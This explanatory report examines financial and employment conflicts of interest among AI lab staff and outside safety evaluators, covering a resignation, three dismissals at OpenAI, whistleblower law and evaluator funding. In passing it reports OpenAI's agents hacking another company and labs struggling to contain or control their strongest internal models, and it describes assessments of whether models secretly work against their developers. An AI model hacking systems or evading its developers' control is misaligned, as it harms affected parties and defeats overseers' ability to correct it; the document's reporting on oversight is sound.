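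Coxon's argument is mainly about competition between the labs, which he thinks are racing to build self-improving systems that nobody may be able to control. He says many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it but conclude that they had better get there first because they expect everyone else to behave irresponsibly. He calls this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take with other people's lives. He was fairly hopeful about an agreement among American labs, because incidents such as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, another AI company, by OpenAI's agents had made one more feasible. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

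In an interview with Axios, published as *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He expected that the pressure to race would later make it cut corners, for example by skipping steps in its oversight of models. Yet his post says that neither company is acting responsibly. The two statements seem consistent only if he thinks that joining the race is irresponsible however carefully a lab tests its models. That seems to be his view, so his case depends on a forecast rather than on misconduct he witnessed.

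Someone in pre-training can see how fast models are improving but may see little of how thoroughly a lab reviews their safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was better placed to judge those reviews. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his public reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

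### What giving up the shares proves

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their stock vests, and that he left after four. The size of his grant is not public, so this example uses an invented recruit with 80,000 RSUs that vest over four years, with a six-month cliff. The grant is worth about $2.1 million at the price in Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer. An eighth of it, or 10,000 shares, vests after six months. Coxon would have reached six months in about November, when Anthropic listed at $83 a share. Two more months of work would have earned the invented recruit $830,000 in shares as well as a salary.

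Someone who cared only about money would have waited, so the timing is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote. It also helps answer people who dismiss talk of extinction as a way to make AI models sound powerful to investors. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

The post is hard to read as an attempt to get richer, even though he still owned OpenAI equity, which could also gain if frightening predictions attract investors to AI in general. He asked for a slowdown that would probably cost OpenAI's shareholders a lot, and he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic. The equity matters more because it may have made his sacrifice easier to bear. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had put most of his family's wealth at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024.

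Sincere people can still be wrong. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees, and if one in a thousand would resign over a fear that later proved mistaken, about five would. Outsiders should therefore expect an occasional dramatic resignation whether or not the danger is real. Many of the colleagues who stayed had seen the same models and were presumably sincere too. His sacrifice is a reason to take his argument seriously, but readers still have to decide whether models will soon be able to improve themselves and whether competition will make labs careless.

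Length of service complicates the comparison with other people who have resigned. Mills pointed out that researchers who left other labs over safety, particularly Google, had worked there for years and that their stock had presumably vested. They probably gave up less equity by leaving, so their departures are weaker evidence of sincerity. But they had more time than a new recruit to learn how their employer made decisions, although this difference matters less in Coxon's case because of his earlier years at OpenAI.

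### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two of the people OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led a 2025 paper on chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes while it solves a problem. They argued that companies should keep these notes readable to people, because the notes can reveal that a model is misbehaving. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

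The most detailed account of the dismissals is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. During the summer, Balesni circulated proposals for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

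Korbak also had professional reasons to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face hack and made Korbak its technical contact. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help examine the records. Korbak says he and Greenblatt used OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff, looking for the source of the leak, asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. They deny sharing confidential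 information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

Each of the three gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them.

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
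| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI gave a broader explanation in public, saying that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI's statement the next day, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

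### Whether the stated reason was a pretext

OpenAI has not said what information it thinks the three mishandled or who received it. Korbak said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The disappearing-message setting may have deleted evidence that would have helped either side, which makes the dispute harder to settle. Korbak describes the setting as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

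OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That explains why it would not publish its evidence, but not why it would withhold the details from the people it dismissed. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns. OpenAI may have had a legal reason not to, since anything it wrote could be used in a lawsuit.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is that it had long tolerated blunt criticism from all three, which makes it less likely that it fired them for being critics. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects these posts.

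On the other side, all three people dismissed were prominent critics. If one employee in ten fitted that description, random selection would produce this result one time in a thousand, but this leak investigation concerned contacts with an outside safety researcher, and the staff with such contacts are mostly people who worry about safety. The investigation would therefore have led to critics even if OpenAI had not been looking for them.

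Earlier dismissals have made outsiders suspicious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

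The public evidence does not show whether the October explanation was a pretext. OpenAI may also have found real breaches of its rules and punished them more harshly because the employees were critics. The three could then be right that they were dismissed for their views, even if they did break OpenAI's policies.

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and explain how staff may deal with outside safety organisations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. It later disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company, so the feared break with METR had not happened. METR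 said, however, that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. METR has since hired Greenblatt. Neither side appears to have published decisive evidence since October.

### What the dismissals cost

Neither OpenAI nor the three former employees appear to have said publicly what happened to their equity. Under normal terms, they would have lost any unvested equity. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after working on their 2025 paper, so neither could have been there for more than 21 months. On a four-year schedule, more than half of each initial grant would still have been unvested.

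Suppose OpenAI granted an employee $6 million of stock that vests evenly over four years, which matches the company's 2025 average of $1.5 million a year. If dismissed after 15 months, the employee would keep $1.875 million and lose $4.125 million. OpenAI has abolished its vesting cliff, but this doesn't change the figures because a twelve-month cliff would already have passed.

The dismissals can also change what other employees expect to lose by objecting. The invented researcher has $2.5 million of unvested equity and estimates a 10% chance of dismissal, for an expected loss of $250,000. If the news from OpenAI raises that estimate to 15%, the expected loss from dismissal rises to $375,000. The $125,000 increase is more than six times the $20,000 that the researcher expects to lose through the share price.

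OpenAI did not publish a specific offence, so even if it acted fairly, a cautious employee may stay away from outside evaluators altogether. If it had published one, other staff could avoid committing it and carry on criticising the company. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but their fear would be understandable. The clear rules requested in the letter, which Mowshowitz quotes, would reduce that fear with little burden on OpenAI and make future violations easier to prove.

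### Which disclosures the law protects

Whether American law protects a whistleblower depends heavily on who receives the information. California generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, made this point about the OpenAI case. He added that he did not think the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups, but that this did not make the dismissals right.

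The three might therefore have a better legal case if OpenAI dismissed them for what they said inside the company than for what they told outsiders. Balesni's conversations with the board member and the executive were internal, as were Korbak's complaints that METR was getting too little access. A message to Greenblatt would probably have no protection, even if it concerned the same risk.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and adds protection for safety reports that do not allege a crime. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act. A reported danger must be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning that a model might cause $200 million of damage would not meet that threshold, but the law also protects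 reports that a lab has violated SB 53.

SB 53 limits this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety researchers should usually qualify, but a pre-training researcher such as Coxon might not. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Such a lawsuit would pressure OpenAI to reveal the reasons it has so far kept private.

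The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover former employees and contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues also note that it would stop companies from using contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. It would protect external reports only to public authorities, so it would not have given the OpenAI staff a general right to brief a nonprofit.

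The bill was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But in July the Senate voted against starting debate on its version of that bill, for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their supporters will have to start again. The next Congress may be receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, and they and allied groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

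The European Union goes further on public disclosure. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law inside their organisation or to the authorities. It also protects those who go public if earlier reports brought no suitable action, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 the directive has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it covers only suspected breaches of EU law, and some of the dangers that worry safety researchers may not involve one. It also does little for researchers in California and London, where the frontier labs do much of their work.

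None of these measures automatically restores forfeited equity. An employee who proved retaliation could ask for their unvested shares to count towards compensation, and the federal bill would add reinstatement and double back pay, but a court would have to decide what the shares were worth and how long the employee would otherwise have stayed. If the invented researcher had a 30% chance of recovering the full $2.5 million after a dismissal, the expected loss would fall from $250,000 to $175,000 before legal costs, which is still nearly nine times the expected loss through the share price.

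The laws would not help someone in Coxon's position. He resigned voluntarily and did not accuse Anthropic of retaliation, so he has no obvious claim to the shares he gave up.

### Doubts among people who still own shares

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

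The report is good evidence against the idea that equity stops people from seeing danger. When it appeared, Anthropic had been listed for less than a week and its employees had been allowed to sell only 10% of their holdings, so many of those who spoke probably had a lot of money in the company they were worried about. But "many" is imprecise, and people with doubts have more reason to talk to a journalist than people without them.

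Most of the employees who spoke to journalists did not give their names. Anonymity protects them from dismissal, the larger risk for most staff, but not from a fall in the share price. One employee's comments will rarely move the share price much, though, so their willingness to speak does not show that they would accept a large loss.

The pacing letter of July 2026, which asked for a coordinated slowdown, gives a better idea of how widespread such concerns are. Wang counted 1,386 signatures from lab employees, including her own, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Signing was safer than speaking alone, and a joint slowdown would cost the signatories less as shareholders than a pause by their own company. The signatures therefore show that many shareholders would accept some delay, but not how many would ask their own employer to stop first.

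The anonymous employees may not have been speaking against their financial interests either. Investors could buy a lab's shares on the news that it has a much stronger model. A lab that doesn't release such a model can still use it to speed up its own research, so shareholders may lose less from a cancelled release than from a halt to training. Coxon's financial interests are easier to assess because he publicly disclosed which shares he had given up and which he still owned. Readers of the Axios report cannot tell whether an unnamed employee has millions of dollars at stake or has already sold their shares.

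## Outside evaluators: who pays them and what they may own

Outside evaluators have no unvested equity in the lab they judge, and the lab cannot dismiss them. They are therefore an obvious remedy for the conflicts of interest of employees who own shares in their lab. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to campaign for outside audits because labs "kind of write their own rules", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At the end of September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House they would work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary, so each lab still chooses its evaluators and negotiates their terms.

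### What outsiders can still lose

An evaluator that charges a lab has a reason to keep the lab happy. Nonprofits can refuse the fee, but they still need access to unreleased models. METR has acknowledged that this access and free use of the labs' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported.

A lab can make an evaluator's work harder without cutting off its access. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Evaluators' own standard suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. There is no sign that OpenAI was punishing SecureBio, but the nonprofit had little choice except to test less. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

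Evaluators may also own shares from an earlier lab job or hope for a new one. Take an invented evaluator who earns $350,000 at a nonprofit and has $2 million of shares left over from an earlier job at the lab under review. A harsh report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost this person $100,000. Now suppose that the evaluator also hopes to return to the lab on $1.87 million a year, and that the report would cut the chance of an offer from 50% to 40%. The expected loss over four years is

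10% × 4 × ($1,870,000 − $350,000) = $608,000.

The prospect of a better-paid job matters six times as much as the shares. It is also harder to regulate, because a nonprofit can't stop its staff from wanting such a job, whereas it can tell them to sell their shares unless a lock-up prevents it.

### Where the evaluators' money comes from

METR and Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI models behave, are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though labs have given it access and tokens (the units they use to measure model usage), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. NPR reported that METR also turns down money from lab employees.

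METR is well funded even though it refuses this money. Funders committed about $71 million to it over six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures are not directly comparable because the commitments may be spread over several years, but $71 million would pay about 200 researchers for a year at the middle of METR's 2026 salary range.

METR also refused payment for reviewing the Hugging Face hack. According to Mother Jones, the three reviewers had only six days in total on site at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

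Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has outside investors, including Anthropic, which invested in April 2025. OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. When Goodfire assesses OpenAI, Anthropic may therefore stand to benefit from bad news about OpenAI, while Goodfire's other owners may hope that OpenAI will make another offer. There is no reason to expect these opposing interests to cancel out.

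Donations can create conflicts of interest too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links between labs, charities and evaluators. He repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspect oil companies. He expects the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that public trust depends on the whole structure, not on anyone's good intentions. His map is good evidence that the field is small and closely connected, but it doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding.

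Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from employees of leading labs. Brundage presents this as a sign that insiders want more accountability. That is plausible, since a lab employee who pays for audits invites scrutiny that could lower the value of their shares. But these donors, like those who give Anthropic stock, could stop giving if an audit went further than they had hoped.

### The evaluators' own rules

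The evaluators have written standards for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, says that labs should not own, govern or do other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them. It also says that evaluators should refuse any reward that depends on their findings and should have funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

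These conditions mostly concern organisations. They would not stop an individual evaluator from owning shares in the lab, although the evaluator's employer would have to disclose and mitigate the conflict.

The forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation is simultaneously employed by the lab or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the lab last month, or has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. He also notes that no specific question would reveal that an evaluator's sister owned shares in the lab, or that the evaluating organization's main donor had invested there.

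This gap showed up in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still no. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. But disclosure alone leaves readers to guess how much the talks mattered. The American Heart Association has a stricter rule for its medical guideline panels, where a member with a relevant financial tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

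METR's own conflict policy has a broader test, which requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. This can catch conflicts that are not on any checklist, such as a close friendship with the head of the team under review, but its weakness is that METR applies the test to itself.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

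After the Hugging Face hack, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems in September 2026. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
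| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | May not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks for the six-week project. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Screening for conflicts is sensible, but it lets the company under review decide which conflicts disqualify a reviewer. OpenAI has more reason to object to a former employee with a grudge than to one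 with a large shareholding, though both have a conflict.

OpenAI's announcement also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a lab and an organisation that judges it. A waiting period helps most if it applies to evaluators who later want to join the lab. If the invented evaluator had to wait a year, the job would be worth three years of higher pay instead of four, and the expected cost of a harsh report would fall from $608,000 to $456,000. A wait that applied only to people leaving the lab would leave the expected cost at $608,000.

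Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms add that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers routinely give companies such time, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a company's safety tests are poor.

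The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because those were the models that worried the employees who spoke to Axios in November. But the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's full findings.

The two nonprofits, Transluce and METR, will also be writing their first reports while still negotiating further access with OpenAI. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, and METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment.

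### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say the programme is far from what Altman offered. Tomek Korbak, one of those dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a damaging story would probably hesitate to make contact, especially after the autumn's dismissals.

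Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments as useful research but noted on his blog, thezvi, that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. It has also said the programme supports its commitments to the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That may be right, because the White House document calls for much less than Altman promised.

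The critics are right on the narrower question of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. OpenAI could still keep the promise in a later phase.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot block METR's reports and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

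Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access, and SecureBio, which has the lowest, needs permission to publish. Anthropic's first embedded partner, announced in September, was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, published days later, would rule out an evaluator with significant business of that kind.

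METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much redaction terms matter. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared under an older agreement that let the company remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up.

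METR still published its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and said the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some evidence that an unpaid evaluator will contradict a lab at an awkward moment, but it is not a strong test, because investors about to buy Anthropic shares may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving so quickly.

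### Funding that labs do not control

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that labs pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each lab might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which for the largest companies in 2025 would have been between $10 million and $50 million each. The same rate applied to Anthropic's $895.4 billion of computing commitments would raise about $450 million over the life of those contracts. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors who worked with a single lab would have to rotate after a set period.

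A pooled fund would remove assessors' fear of losing a customer, since an assessor who upset one lab could still get work from the fund. Labs could stop contributing to a voluntary fund if it appointed assessors they disliked, but a compulsory levy would prevent this. The fund would also not give assessors access to models. That would take a law requiring labs to admit whichever assessor the fund sent.

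A regulator could also assign evaluators to labs and bill the labs. Labs could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator, but evaluators would depend on the regulator instead. The US government's centre for testing AI shows the risk. Its budget is $10 million a year, about a seventh of what funders committed to METR in six months, and it has stopped publishing its research. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A regulator like that might protect evaluators from the labs but expose them to politicians who want the labs to succeed.

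Insurers might be better customers. An insurer that has to pay for AI accidents wants to know how likely they are, so it has little use for a flattering report. Brundage expects insurers to start asking for audits. But Koivula and Tlaie think this would require stronger liability laws, because a lab that doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, under a law enacted in July 2026. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will still want to be hired again the following year. The independence requirement's effect on other conflicts of interest will depend on whether regulators and courts apply it to an auditor's shares, other contracts with the developer and pending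 job offers.

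## The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash instead of equity

US rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, but frontier labs pay their own risk evaluators largely in shares. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Scholl (2024) argued that labs should pay these evaluators in cash.

### Scholl's argument

Adam Scholl notes that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. The people responsible for warning of danger could therefore lose huge sums by doing so. Scholl concludes that companies could avoid this conflict of interest simply by paying them in cash.

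The first premise still holds, since labs were advertising safety jobs with equity throughout 2026. The second concerns a company that stops, which would cost shareholders far more than a delay. Suppose that a halt would cut a lab's value by 60%. The invented researcher with $4 million of equity, if given a 10% chance of causing the halt, would expect to lose

10% × 60% × $4 million = $240,000.

That is twelve times the expected loss from a delay, and almost as much as the $250,000 expected loss from dismissal. The argument is therefore strongest when the question is whether the company should continue at all. But few researchers have a 10% chance of halting a company, and most of the people who do are executives.

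Paying risk evaluators in cash removes only part of their financial stake in the company. It cuts the link between their wealth and the share price, but they can still lose their jobs.

### What it would cost

One commenter estimated that mid-level researchers at large labs earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 such researchers would cost about $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and that a successful company can always sell more shares to investors and pay its staff with the proceeds.

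The replies look even stronger now. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Replacing that with cash for 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year, about 2% of what the company spent on share buybacks in 2026.

The harder problem is that cash and shares worth the same on the day of the offer may not stay equal in value. Investors paid the equivalent of $14.10 for an Anthropic share in September 2025, and $83 at the listing fourteen months later. If an evaluator had taken $1 million in cash at the earlier date, a colleague who took $1 million in shares would have had $5.9 million by the listing. A lab could pay evaluators extra for missing such gains, but nobody knows in advance how much would be fair.

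### Whether colleagues would listen

A commenter who supported the proposal said the best objection he knew of was that when evaluators own as much stock as everyone else, raising an alarm costs them money, so colleagues have a reason to believe them. Evaluators on separate terms might also look like a rival camp, and the rest of the company might resist their decisions. Another participant disagreed, saying that a company with a sound process would decide in advance how to respond to each level of risk, so it wouldn't matter how loyal the evaluator seemed. The first commenter agreed but didn't expect real labs to work that way.

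Evaluators who own stock in their company are less likely to warn of a risk, but their warnings are more credible and their approvals less credible. Labs have released many models, and each release required someone to judge the risk acceptable, so outsiders mostly have to decide whether to trust approvals. Paying evaluators in cash is therefore better for outsiders. Inside the company, however, an evaluator who can tell colleagues that they will all lose money together may be more persuasive than one with no money at stake.

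### Equity as a stake in the future

Another commenter worried that people who receive all their pay up front no longer have a stake in the future they are supposed to protect. Experiments in accounting give this concern some support.

In an experiment reported in *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?*, Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009) had participants play members of an audit committee, the group of directors that appoints and oversees a company's outside auditor. One group received bonuses tied to current investors' wealth, another received bonuses tied to future investors' wealth, and a third received no stock-like pay. The first group favoured overly optimistic accounts, the second favoured overly cautious ones, and the third was the most objective.

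Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support* describes a study of 56 real committee members that supports the same conclusion. Each member read about a dispute between managers and an auditor, and was told to imagine one of three pay packages: all cash, 80% in options that would vest that year, or 80% in long-term options. Those who imagined being paid in long-term options were more likely to side with the auditor. With about 19 people per group, the result is suggestive at best.

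If over-caution about a dangerous model is the safer mistake, equity that an evaluator must hold for ten years might be better than cash. But false accounts usually hurt future shareholders when they are discovered, whereas a dangerous model can do most of its harm to people who own no shares. Lab employees also rarely have to hold their equity for nearly that long. These experiments cannot show that money biases people without their noticing, because the participants may have known which answer paid.

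The LessWrong discussion produced other ways to give evaluators a stake in the future:

- "Windfall equity" would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Someone would have to decide when that had happened, and a delayed release might delay the payout too.
- A large prize would go to evaluators whose warnings proved correct, with no pay before then. One reply was that this would exclude people without other income. A warning that the company heeds is also hard to prove correct, because the accident never happens.
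- Personal liability would make those who control or finance AI development pay for failures. The commenter who suggested it recalled that American bankers faced extra liability for bank failures before the 1930s.

Liability is the most promising of these for executives, who have the most power to prevent an accident. It would work poorly for evaluators, since few people would take a job in which one missed flaw could bankrupt them.

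### Joe Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to accept equity when he left the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in November 2025 to join Anthropic. His job there was to help design the character of its model Claude and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He also acknowledged that equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt Anthropic's business. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

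Scholl asked Carlsmith why he would take the equity at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. Money could bias his reading of the evidence, and even a shareholder who reads the evidence correctly may want something that is bad for the world. He thought refusing the equity would greatly reduce both problems, although a cash salary could also make him reluctant to annoy people. His reasons for accepting it were the money he could donate and things he wanted for himself, such as security, the freedom to fund his own projects and help for his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and to divest or give it up later if he changed his mind.

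His openness about his own interests makes the account more believable. The plan's weakness is that equity becomes harder to give up as its value grows. Anthropic stock worth $1 million in autumn 2025 would be worth $5.9 million at the listing price, and someone making the same choice would have had to give up that larger sum.

Carlsmith also distinguished four policies that are easy to confuse:

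| Policy | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Pay all staff in cash | Removes the conflict for executives too, but stock pay equalled about 46% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 |
| Pay only safety staff in cash, at a similar total | Removes their link to the share price for a modest sum |
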